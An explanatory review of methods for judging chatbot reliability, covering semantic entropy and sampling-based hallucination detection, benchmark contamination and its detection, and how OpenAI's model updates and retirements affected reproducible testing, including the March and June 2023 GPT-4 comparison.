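Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other when read as a reply to the question. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy of the three wordings is 0.94. Grouping the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a semantic entropy of 0.33.

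In tests on trivia questions with OPT, a family of openly available models, the largest model's ten sampled answers to a question had 3.9 different meanings on average when its answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 (chance is 0.5), and counting the meanings had one of 0.79.

This version of semantic entropy required the probability of each answer. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) added a version for black-box access, where those probabilities are unavailable. It uses the share of samples that fall into a group as P(group). If eight of ten sampled answers are Paris and two are London, the semantic entropy is 0.50. The researchers found that this worked about as well as using the probabilities.

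They also changed how the probability version handles samples, and the 2024 formula weights each group by its probability. The formula that Kuhn and colleagues printed gave every group equal weight, which would produce 1.20 instead of 0.33 in the Paris example.

Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect only confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets may name the right variant on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy. The test counted every kind of error, including those the method isn't designed to catch.

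Biographies needed extra steps, because one version may discuss a person's family where another discusses their career. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers calculated the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

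The grouping can go wrong when answers differ in detail. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a probable confabulation.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Sampling can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking ChatGPT whether 3,691 is prime. It is, but ChatGPT answered no each time, claiming twice that it was divisible by 7 and 13 and once that it was divisible by 7 and 19. Since the verdict never changed, a consistency check would accept it. Popular misconceptions like those TruthfulQA tests are likely to cause the same problem.

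Disagreement between sampled answers can also make a true answer look invented. ChatGPT correctly answered a question about US senators at temperature zero, but gave several wrong answers at a higher temperature.

Farquhar acknowledged the first problem in a University of Oxford announcement (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how serious the problem is. They called an error self-consistent if the main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. On trivia and science questions with four openly available models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones.

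The low scores partly follow from the definition, since an error that all the samples repeat has little or no semantic entropy. The more informative result is that as models grew larger, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Sampling may therefore catch a smaller share of mistakes as models improve. However, Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, and some of the self-consistent errors would probably have varied at a temperature of 1.

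In long answers, one invention can make the next one harder to detect. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tested four small Qwen models and compared the first claim in each run of unsupported claims with those that directly followed it. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the later claims, although there were nearly four times as many of them. This is probably because the model treats its first mistake as given and continues confidently from there. SelfCheckGPT may be less affected, because each of its samples starts again from the original request.

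### Rewording the question and asking a second model

Zhang and colleagues proposed two remedies in November 2023. The first rephrases the question, as logical consistency tests do. A model writes ten questions with the same meaning as the original, and the chatbot answers each one. When asked whether 3,691 could be divided only by 1 and itself, ChatGPT correctly answered yes, contradicting its earlier answer. The program has to compare question-and-answer pairs, because "yes" to one wording can mean the same as "no" to another. The score is the share of these pairs that disagree with the original.

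The second remedy is to put the original and reworded questions to another model. These are the AUROCs for ChatGPT's answers to two sets of general-knowledge questions, with Guanaco-33B, an openly available model, as the second model:

| What the program compares | HotpotQA | NQ-open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers to the same question | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| Answers to reworded questions | 0.813 | 0.772 |
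| The second model's answers | 0.880 | 0.727 |
| Reworded questions and second model combined | 0.870 | 0.772 |

Zhang and colleagues report much larger gains on two sets of yes-or-no questions. Rewording raised the AUROC from 0.659 to 0.994 on prime numbers and from 0.561 to 0.997 on questions about senators. These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because every number in the first set was prime, so the right answer was always yes, and in the second set it was always no. If rewording merely made ChatGPT more inclined to say yes when asked whether a number is prime, the method would score almost perfectly even if ChatGPT didn't know which numbers are prime. A fair test would also have included numbers that are not prime.

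The second model must also be able to answer questions on the subject. In a version of the senator test with only false answers, rewording the question alone caught 97.0% of them, but adding Guanaco as the second model reduced this to 85.6% because Guanaco often declined to answer.

In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence for using a second model. They first trained a neural network on the agreement between each pair of one model's answers to estimate how much anyone could learn from such samples. The best existing methods came close to this estimated limit, which suggests better formulas for the same samples would bring little improvement.

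Comparing the samples with answers from another model, the verifier, raised the limit on how well invented facts could be detected. With Llama-3-70B as the verifier, the AUROC rose by 0.07 to 0.10 on average, depending on the question set. Even a weaker verifier could help, since two models often make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%.

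To save money, Xue and colleagues used the verifier only when the samples neither clearly agreed nor clearly disagreed. The saving was modest, because they still had to call the verifier for 72% to 87% of the questions to keep 95% of the improvement. If the samples agree strongly, the program accepts the answer without using the verifier, so the self-consistent errors that most need checking may never be checked.

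Another method needs only one extra answer. In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3 each question again, but started its answer with "I am not sure but it could be". On HotpotQA, 88% of the correct answers stayed the same, compared with 45% of the wrong ones. The method doesn't seem to depend on expressing doubt, because starting with "It must be" separated the two groups slightly better (83% against 33%). With either opening, a large minority of wrong answers stayed the same, so the method would miss them.

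### Comparisons from 2026

Most of these results come from researchers testing their own methods. OpenHalDet, the comparison by Li and colleagues that gave mixed results for stated confidence, tested the methods under the same conditions. It included two variants of SelfCheckGPT and the version of semantic entropy that uses probabilities, all with five samples per question. These are the average AUROCs for question answering:

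| Method | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen3 (8B) | Qwen3 (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, similarity | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Word probabilities of one answer | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Detector trained on the model's internal numbers | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

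The word probabilities of a single answer did at least as well as the sampling methods on all four models, whereas sampling had done better in the 2023 test on GPT-3's biographies. This may be because OpenHalDet judged whole answers to questions instead of single sentences from biographies, used a quarter as many samples, and left out SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant, which had performed best. ChatGPT's word probabilities weren't available in early 2023, so people testing it then couldn't have used them anyway.

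Semantic entropy also scored much lower than the 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues had reported. They used ten samples, and their question sets had no multiple-choice questions, whose answers can vary little in wording.

The best method depends on the task. On mathematics with Llama 3.1, the entailment variant scored 0.81, ahead of word probabilities at 0.78, while semantic entropy was close to chance at 0.51. The trained detector in the last row did well on most tasks, but it needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on a closed chatbot. Sampling methods need the most computation because the model has to answer every question several times.

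*BEACON* (2026) reports similarly low AUROCs for sampling on its own benchmark: 0.595 for semantic entropy and 0.579 for the best of several approximations of SelfCheckGPT. Its own detector reached 0.825 in its best run by combining 31 signals, including semantic entropy, the stability of answers to paraphrased questions and the consistency of the model's reasoning. The gap suggests that agreement between samples is more useful as one signal among many than alone, although the same researchers made the detector, the benchmark and the approximations.

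## Test questions that the model may have seen in training

A chatbot's score on a set of questions predicts how it will do on other questions only if the set was not in its training data. The older benchmarks used in 2023 had been on the web for years, so developers could easily have collected them along with other training text. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data includes test questions, with or without the answers.

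### What contamination does to a score

Suppose a chatbot can work out or recall the answers to 60% of a test's questions, but has also memorised the answers to a random fifth of the test. It gets all the memorised questions right and 60% of the others:

score = 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%

The extra eight points don't measure how the chatbot will answer other people's questions. They would also put it ahead of an uncontaminated chatbot with a true accuracy of 65%. The size of the increase depends on which questions the chatbot memorised. Its score would stay at 60% if it would have answered them all correctly anyway, and rise to 80% if it would have missed them all.

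In *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) distinguished three things a model may have been trained on: the guidelines for labelling the data, the original texts, and the labels or answers. They considered an experiment completely invalid if the model had been trained on the answers to the test questions.

Learned knowledge is harder to distinguish from memorized test answers when the test covers facts. A chatbot can only learn that Canberra is the capital of Australia from its training text, and the test is meant to detect such learning. But if that text included the test's own question and answer, the model may reproduce the answer without being able to use the fact elsewhere.

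*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) describes two ways that benchmarks get into training data. Some are made from text that was already on the web, such as film reviews, and others reach the web when somebody uploads them. The share of a benchmark's inputs (the questions or texts without their answers) found in C4, a large collection of web text, ranged from under 2% to over 50%. Aiyappa and colleagues consider leaked inputs less serious than leaked answers, but cite evidence that exposure to text from the same field can improve a model's performance.

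### The same test on successive versions of ChatGPT

ChatGPT's users may also have given OpenAI test questions by entering them into the chatbot. Aiyappa and colleagues looked for signs of this in March 2023, using their test on tweets for or against a politician or cause. Bowen Zhang and two colleagues had already tried the same tweets on ChatGPT and published the scores on 30 December 2022. If OpenAI had then trained the model on the conversations from that earlier test, later versions should have scored higher.

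The scores below are micro-F1, calculated from labels rather than shared words. Precision is the share of the chatbot's "favour" and "against" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of actual "favour" and "against" tweets that it labels correctly.

| Version | Hillary Clinton | Feminist movement | Legalization of abortion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, Zhang's scores | 79.5 | 68.4 | 58.2 | 68.7 |
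| 30 January 2023 | 87.8 | 83.2 | 72.4 | 81.2 |
| 13 February 2023, ChatGPT Plus | 82.9 | 75.9 | 65.6 | 74.8 |

The average gains over the first version were 12.46 and 6.1 points. Either contamination or a better model could explain them. Aiyappa and colleagues mention anecdotal reports that OpenAI's updates had made ChatGPT more restricted and less impressive, which would count against a general improvement.

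Growing exposure does not easily explain why the February version did worse than the January one. Aiyappa and colleagues suggest several other possible reasons. Each February tweet was submitted in a separate conversation, unlike the January tweets. Training on new material might also have erased some of what the model learned earlier, or OpenAI might have made the model more diplomatic.

Results on a second set of tweets, about Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders, are some evidence against contamination through use. Zhang's team had also tried these tweets on ChatGPT, but the February version gained only 0.74 points. However, the first version had already scored about 81.5, so there was less room for improvement.

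The baseline is also uncertain. OpenAI had withdrawn the first version of ChatGPT, so Aiyappa and colleagues relied on Zhang's paper, which reported two kinds of F1 with definitions that seemed identical. They guessed which one was micro-F1. The opposite guess would still give gains of about 11 and 5 points, but they asked about each tweet only once, so they could not estimate how much the scores vary by chance. They say their result "cannot prove nor disprove" that leakage happened, and that their own study may have contaminated ChatGPT.

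### How much test data researchers sent to ChatGPT

Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, audited the first year of research on ChatGPT, up to early October 2023. They identified 255 papers on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and kept the 212 relevant ones, leaving out those with little or no testing. In 90 of the 212, researchers had used ChatGPT's web page. OpenAI stated in its policy on such conversations that "we may use your content to train our models", but it excluded text sent through the API from 1 March 2023.

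These 90 papers exposed about 4.7 million samples (questions, tweets and other test items) from 263 datasets. For just over half the datasets, the researchers had entered more than 95% of the whole set or of the portion they used. The set of tweets in Aiyappa and colleagues' first test was exposed almost completely.

The total is a rough estimate. If a paper didn't mention taking a sample, Balloccu and colleagues assumed that its researchers had entered the whole dataset. This is plausible for some large datasets, because researchers could use unofficial tools like the one Aiyappa and colleagues used. About 94% of the samples came from datasets that the papers treated as a whole, and only 5.6% from portions identified as test or development data. On the other hand, Balloccu and colleagues could not count unpublished experiments.

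Exposure does not show that OpenAI trained on the data. The policy allowed the company to use conversations, but outsiders do not know which ones it used. Users could opt out, though Balloccu and colleagues found no evidence that any of the researchers had. They did not test whether ChatGPT does better on exposed datasets, leaving that to later work. They nevertheless write that the impressive performance of closed models "can often be explained by data contamination", and cite Aiyappa and colleagues, whose study does not establish this.

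If OpenAI used the conversations, they may have been more useful for training than ordinary web text. Researchers had typed instructions along with the test items, and some had included correct answers as worked examples. Where they had not, contractors who wrote or ranked answers for OpenAI could in effect have supplied the correct ones. A search for known benchmarks might miss these test items, because researchers often cut or altered the questions.

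### Asking the chatbot to recite the test

The simplest way to check for contamination is to ask the model to recite the test, which requires only sending prompts and reading the replies. Sainz and colleagues report that ChatGPT could generate parts of several well-known datasets, including CoNLL-2003, which tests whether programs can find names in text. They suggest measuring contamination as the share of items that a model reproduces when given the items just before them.

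Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, gave the model more help by naming the dataset and the portion in the prompt and supplying the beginning of an item with its label. The prompt then asked for the rest exactly as it appeared in the dataset. They tested ten random items from each of 14 portions of seven datasets. If a model produced one exact copy or two near copies, they classified the whole portion as contaminated.

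Using this rule, two human experts concluded that GPT-4 had been trained on the test or validation portions of AG News, WNLI and XSum. For GPT-3.5, they found signs of contamination only in XSum's test portion. GPT-4 was also used to judge the copies automatically, with a reported accuracy of 92% to 100%, measured against the experts' verdicts. Because the experts had applied the same rule to the same texts, this figure shows how well GPT-4 could recognize a copy but doesn't test whether a copy proves contamination.

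Two checks support the rule, both using data that the models were known to have trained on. After Golchin and Surdeanu deliberately trained GPT-3.5 on three datasets, it produced at least one exact copy from each. GPT-4 produced near copies of training questions from GSM8K, which OpenAI had said it used to train the model. Neither check measured how often the rule wrongly flags data that a model has not seen.

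False alarms are likely when the rest of an item is easy to guess. One WNLI item begins with a dog chasing a cat up a tree, followed by "It waited at the top." GPT-4 completed the item correctly: "The cat waited at the top." Someone who knew that WNLI tests what pronouns refer to could have written the same sentence without having seen the item.

In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) measured this problem by giving seven openly available models the beginnings of mathematics problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came close to the original ending in 31.5% of cases with at most eight words left, but in only 5.5% of those with at least 25 left. Anand also used problems from a 2026 competition held after all seven models were released. Given 80% of each problem, the models reproduced the rest exactly in 6.2% of cases, often because it was a stock request such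 as "Find m+n". Given 60% or less, they produced no exact copies.

Comparing models helps to distinguish memory from guessing, because other models should also be able to guess an easy ending. Anand therefore counted close matches only on problems where models from other families typically did badly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had such matches on 11.4% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark, while no model outside the Qwen2.5 family had them on more than 1.6%.

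The same caution applies to multiple-choice tests. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) cites a study that tested GPT-4 on MMLU, the set of exam questions that OpenAI had used to measure calibration. GPT-4 exactly reproduced a missing answer option 57% of the time. This suggests memorization, but a model can work out some missing options from the question and the other options.

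A model's failure to recite a test is weak evidence that the test wasn't in its training data. Providers may use filters to stop their chatbots from reproducing protected text. Golchin and Surdeanu tried Sainz and colleagues' method on GPT-4 and got no clear result for any of the 14 portions, which they think was due to such filters. Later training can also change what a model recites. An earlier study found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the endings of 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems exactly, but in Anand's test, a model that DeepSeek made from it did so for only 2.6%. The newer model may still benefit from having seen the problems, though Anand notes that this is unproven.

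A model can also learn from a test question without memorising it word for word. Sainz and colleagues speculate that this would give the model little advantage, but they do not settle the issue.

### Missing names in novels

Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, devised a test that is much harder to pass by guessing. They took 100 short passages from each of 571 works of fiction. Every passage contained one character's name and no other names. They hid the name and asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to fill it in. One of the researchers tried the task without looking anything up and got no names right. Answering "Mary" every time would have scored 0.6%.

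GPT-4 supplied 98% of the missing names in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and ChatGPT supplied 82%. For the first Harry Potter book, they scored 76% and 43%. Both scored far lower on most books. On English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain, GPT-4 averaged 2.0% and ChatGPT 0.9%.

A high score shows that a model knows passages from a book, but not that OpenAI trained it on a complete copy, because reviews, study guides and quotation pages also reproduce many passages. Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better on books whose text appeared more often in web searches. A low score is even harder to interpret. ChatGPT correctly filled in only 10% of the names in Jane Austen's *Emma*, compared with 70% for GPT-4, although the novel is freely available online and was probably in the training data of both.

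Chang and colleagues also tested whether familiarity with a book affected other results. They showed the models a 250-word passage and asked when the book was first published. These were the average errors:

| Model | Most familiar tenth of the books | Least familiar tenth |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.3 years | 29.8 years |
| GPT-4 | 0.6 years | 14.5 years |

A test that used only famous novels would greatly overestimate how well the models could date obscure ones. For a famous book, the models may have reproduced a memorized date instead of inferring one from the language. Familiarity had no clear effect when GPT-4 estimated how much time passed within a passage, where the answer depends on the passage itself.

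### Marker strings and the order of the questions

Some benchmarks carry a marker, a unique string of characters that developers can search for to keep the files out of their training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, has one. Aiyappa and colleagues explain that outsiders with grey-box access to a model can also look for contamination by checking whether the model gives the marker an unusually high or low probability.

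Parts of BIG-bench got into GPT-4's training data despite the marker. Sainz and colleagues recount that OpenAI reported this as an accident and did not use the benchmark to evaluate the model. A model that does not reproduce the marker may still have been trained on the questions, because people can copy them to other pages without it.

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, developed a statistical test based on the order of the questions. In most benchmarks, the order is arbitrary. A model that has never seen the file should therefore find the published order no more probable than a shuffled one, whereas a model that has memorised it should prefer the published order. The tester divides the benchmark into blocks and calculates for each one:

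difference = log P(published order) − average log P(shuffled orders)

If the average difference over all the blocks is further above zero than chance would explain, the model has probably seen the file. The tester knows the rate of false alarms in advance, which is an advantage over asking a model to recite the test. Despite the paper's title, the method needs grey-box access, because the tester must obtain the probability that the model assigns to a supplied text.

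Oren and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets, each included between one and 100 times. Their method for detecting test sets in training data found all seven that appeared at least ten times, including TruthfulQA, but none of the three that appeared once. In further trials, it detected some sets that appeared twice and became reliable at about four copies.

They then tested four openly available models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. Three of the benchmarks, ARC, BoolQ and OpenbookQA, were also in Shen and colleagues' test of ChatGPT, but the result does not show whether ChatGPT had seen their questions in training. Even for the four models, the method could have missed questions that appeared in the training data only once, in a different order or in different words.

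*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the method to several small open models, using multilingual test sets such as XQUAD, and reported contamination in all but one of the models. Some of these results may be false alarms, because the method fails if the published order isn't arbitrary. Oren and colleagues had to leave out 14 parts of MMLU that the method flagged even in models that could not have seen them. XQUAD asks several questions about each passage, and if these appear together, a model may assign a higher probability to the published order even if it has never seen it.

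### What developers check

Developers can search their own training data for test questions, but they define a match differently. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) describes several definitions. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for any sequence of 13 words that a test item shared with the training text. For PaLM, Google counted an item as contaminated if at least 70% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the training data.

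OpenAI searched GPT-4's pretraining data for 50-character strings from the test questions, ignoring spaces and symbols. It then compared the model's scores with and without the matching questions. In the example at the start of this section, a perfect search would reveal the problem because removing the matching questions would lower the score from 68% to 60%. OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect on GPT-4's exam results. It acknowledged that small differences in wording could hide a match and that it had not checked the data used for training on human feedback.

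AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* called this method "superficial and sloppy". The article suggests checking whether rewording a question changes the model's answer, and cites a business-school exam question that ChatGPT got wrong after the researcher Melanie Mitchell changed some details that would not have fooled a person. However, ChatGPT also changed its answers to reworded questions in the consistency tests, where memorization was not the obvious cause, so such changes are weak evidence that a model saw the questions in training.

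There is better evidence that exact matching misses reworded questions. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) introduced a search that also accepts words with similar meanings. The search flagged 36 test items that exact matching had missed. A manual check confirmed contamination in many of them, but some were false alarms.

Matching can also exaggerate the problem, because a match does not show that the model benefited. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) searched the training text of Llama 1, an open model, and marked more than half the items as contaminated in 8 of 13 datasets. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, more than half the items were potentially contaminated in a quarter of the benchmarks, but in most cases leaving out the matching items hardly changed the score. This comparison is only fair if the remaining items are about as difficult as the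 ones removed.

### Private and freshly written questions

Testers can avoid many of these problems by keeping their questions secret. *M-GATE*, a test of grammar and translation, publishes its results but keeps the test set private and releases only examples that are not in the live test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that benchmarks now commonly offer a public sample alongside a private set, and that their makers often update the questions.

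Keeping test questions and answers secret makes errors in them harder to find. Google's researchers could correct SimpleQA's wrong reference answers because OpenAI had published them. Testing a closed chatbot also means sending the questions to its provider, so the secrecy of a private test depends on how the provider handles that data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes having a trusted third party run the tests, but warns that this creates bottlenecks.

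A private test can also leak over time. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) raises this concern about FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, because the questions stay the same. Regularly replacing the questions limits the damage from any leak.

Testers can build new questions from recent events. AntiLeakBench, which *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* cites as an example, automatically collects facts that changed after a model's training data ended. This works well for testing whether a chatbot can read or search for new information. It can't test what a chatbot remembers from training, because those facts weren't in the training data. Testing that requires new questions about facts from before the training data ended.

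Rewriting an existing benchmark can also reveal contamination. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* describes a 2025 replacement for MMLU with newly collected and reworded questions. The replacement's makers concluded that the models they tested had clearly seen the original. A lower score on a replacement is good evidence of this only if the new questions are no harder than the old ones.

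Recently published test questions are not always new, as *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes. According to Anand, several problems in the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, resembled ones that were already online before the contest. *Uncheatable Eval* uses no questions and instead measures how well models predict newly published text. This method requires the probabilities a model assigns to words, and it does not directly measure whether a chatbot's answers are true.

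Replacing the questions also makes progress harder to track, because a higher score may only mean that the new questions are easier. To compare an old model with a new one, testers must give both the same questions, which they can do only while the provider still offers the old model.

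## Updates, withheld details and repeatable results

Other researchers can check a chatbot's test score only if they can ask the same model the same questions. In 2023 they often could not do this, because OpenAI kept replacing its models and disclosed little about them.

### What testers could not hold fixed

On the ChatGPT web page, OpenAI chose which version of the model answered, and could also add its own instructions to the user's message and filter inputs and outputs. Testers saw none of this. If ChatGPT answered a question on Friday but refused it on Monday, the cause could be a new model, a new hidden instruction, a new filter or the ordinary randomness of its answers.

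The API gave testers more control, including a choice of model snapshots that would stay the same. But the API's model might not behave like the one on the web page, which was the version most people used.

Even API users could lose track of which version they were using. The name gpt-3.5-turbo pointed to whichever version OpenAI recommended. In March 2023, OpenAI planned to move it to a new version in April. The move came on 27 June instead, according to OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), which also calls it the first update to these models. A paper that names only "gpt-3.5-turbo" and gives no dates could therefore be reporting results from either version.

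### The March and June versions of GPT-4

In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The first version tested the models on recognizing prime numbers, responding to sensitive questions, writing code and solving visual puzzles.

The prime-number test drew the most attention. Chen and colleagues asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 answered 97.6% correctly in March but only 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5 improved. Both models also produced less code that ran without editing in June than in March.

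Many users already suspected that GPT-4 had got worse, and some believed that OpenAI had weakened it to save money. OpenAI denied this, and Zaharia confirmed that the paper did not suggest it.

### Only primes

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, explained in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the test was flawed because all 500 numbers were prime. A program that always answered "prime" would score 100%, and one that always answered "not prime" would score zero, though neither would check whether any number was prime.

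Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tested the same snapshots on 500 composite numbers (numbers that are not prime). The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered that they were prime, and the June version nearly always answered that they were not. They concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the default guess had changed.

When asked whether 19,997 is prime, the March version listed 33 possible divisors and wrote that none of them worked, without showing any division. The answer was right, but the written steps are not evidence that the model checked the divisors.

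Their second objection was to the code test. The June version of GPT-4 added text around its programs, including marks that make code display neatly on a web page. Chen and colleagues had tested whether the whole reply would run as a program, so a reply with this added text failed even if its code was correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities from its behaviour. A model gets its capabilities mainly from pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat often. Later training is cheaper and more frequent, and it affects which capabilities appear in response to a given prompt. They saw changed behaviour in the results but no evidence of lost capability.

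### The revised paper

Chen and colleagues later revised the paper, adding composite numbers and several new tasks. GPT-4's accuracy on primes and composites together fell from 84% in March to 51% in June.

If half the numbers were prime, a model that always answered "not prime" would score 50%, so the June result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation. The March result fits less well, because if GPT-4 still labeled 97.6% of the primes correctly, it must also have labeled about 70% of the composites correctly to reach 84%.

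The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30 so that the models couldn't succeed by methods such as looking at the last digit. Only about one in twenty composites between 1,000 and 20,000 has no factor that small. The revised paper's examples include 16,450 and 9,175, which the March version correctly rejected because the first is divisible by 2 and the second by 5. That version could apparently recognize composites with small factors but mistook those without them for primes.

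These are some of the other results:

| Task and measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting "happy" numbers, correct | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Opinion surveys, gave an opinion | 97.6% | 22.1% | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| Sensitive questions, answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Coding problems, reply passed as written | 52.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% |
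| Coding problems, passed after removing extra text | 52.0% | 70.0% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| Questions answered by searching Wikipedia, exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% | 22.8% | 14.0% |

The two coding rows confirm the objection about formatting. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, GPT-4's results showed an improvement instead of the apparent collapse. With only 50 problems, the gain amounts to nine more solutions and could be partly chance. But the prompt had asked for code only, and if a company had fed the replies straight into other software, its system would have broken in June.

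Formatting also distorted the Wikipedia test, this time by lowering the March version's score. The models worked inside LangChain, a popular software package that required replies in a fixed format. In one case, the March version of GPT-4 correctly found that two politicians were both Democrats, but LangChain could not read the reply and returned an error. The rise from 1.2% to 37.8% is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 had learned more facts.

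Of the falls in accuracy, the one on happy numbers has the clearest explanation. A number is happy if repeatedly adding the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. The number 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. Each of the 500 questions asked how many happy numbers a short range contained and included an instruction to think step by step. GPT-4's average reply shrank from about 2,160 characters in March to 10 in June, because the June version gave only the final number.

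Chen and colleagues also asked the questions without the instruction to reason:

| Version of GPT-4 | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 27.0% | 83.6% | 56.6 points |
| June | 32.0% | 35.2% | 3.2 points |

When neither version had to reason in writing, the June version did slightly better than the March one. Nearly all of the drop therefore came from the June version's failure to follow the instruction to reason in writing. This fits the distinction between capability and behaviour, and in October Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) summarized the problem as a need for slightly different prompts. Still, anyone who reused a prompt that had worked in March got far worse answers.

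Chen and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. Part of their evidence has the same formatting problem as before. When they asked GPT-4 to answer yes or no in square brackets, its success rate fell from 99.5% in March to 0.5% in June. The June version did use brackets, but it wrote "Yes" with a capital letter, which they counted as a failure. Their results on sensitive questions are harder to dismiss. When told not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model" in its responses, GPT-4 complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June.

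Random variation doesn't explain all these changes. GPT-3.5 gave a different response to 27% of the survey questions in June than in March. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, only 2.8% of the responses changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

An overall score can also hide changes in individual answers. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only 4.5 points between the March and June versions, from 86.6% to about 82%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some changes corrected mistakes and others introduced new ones. A doctor who had checked an answer from the March version couldn't assume that the June version would give the same one.

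The comparison is strong evidence that OpenAI's updates changed how the models responded to identical prompts, sometimes enough to reverse a test result. It does not establish that GPT-4 lost any ability between March and June. On 20 July, OpenAI acknowledged that although most of its measures had improved, "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse".

### Snapshots and their retirement

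Researchers could investigate this dispute because OpenAI kept snapshots available. Chen and colleagues could question the March version after OpenAI had released its successor, and Narayanan and Kapoor could then put new questions to the same versions. Testers had to trust OpenAI's promise not to alter a snapshot, but they could repeat old questions to check for changes.

OpenAI kept snapshots for a limited time. It first guaranteed gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 only until 1 June 2023, later set a closing date of 13 September 2023, and then extended it to at least June 2024 after customers objected. The final dates for the four snapshots in the comparison come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of retired models, and an earlier edition of the same list:

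| Snapshot | Released | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | March 2023 | 13 September 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | June 2023 | 13 September 2024 |
| gpt-4-0314 | March 2023 | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | June 2023 | 23 October 2026 |

OpenAI limited the two March 2023 snapshots to existing users from 10 January 2024, so research groups without earlier access could no longer use them to try to reproduce results from spring 2023.

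After a company shuts down a model, researchers can regrade saved answers but can't ask the model new questions. If OpenAI had already withdrawn the March version of GPT-4 by July 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor could still have noticed that all the numbers were prime, but they could not have tested how that version responded to composite numbers.

On a Monday in March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would end support that Thursday for another model, Codex, according to AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. Researchers had used Codex, which writes code, in about a hundred papers. After complaints, OpenAI kept it available through a programme for researchers for a limited time, but didn't say how long.

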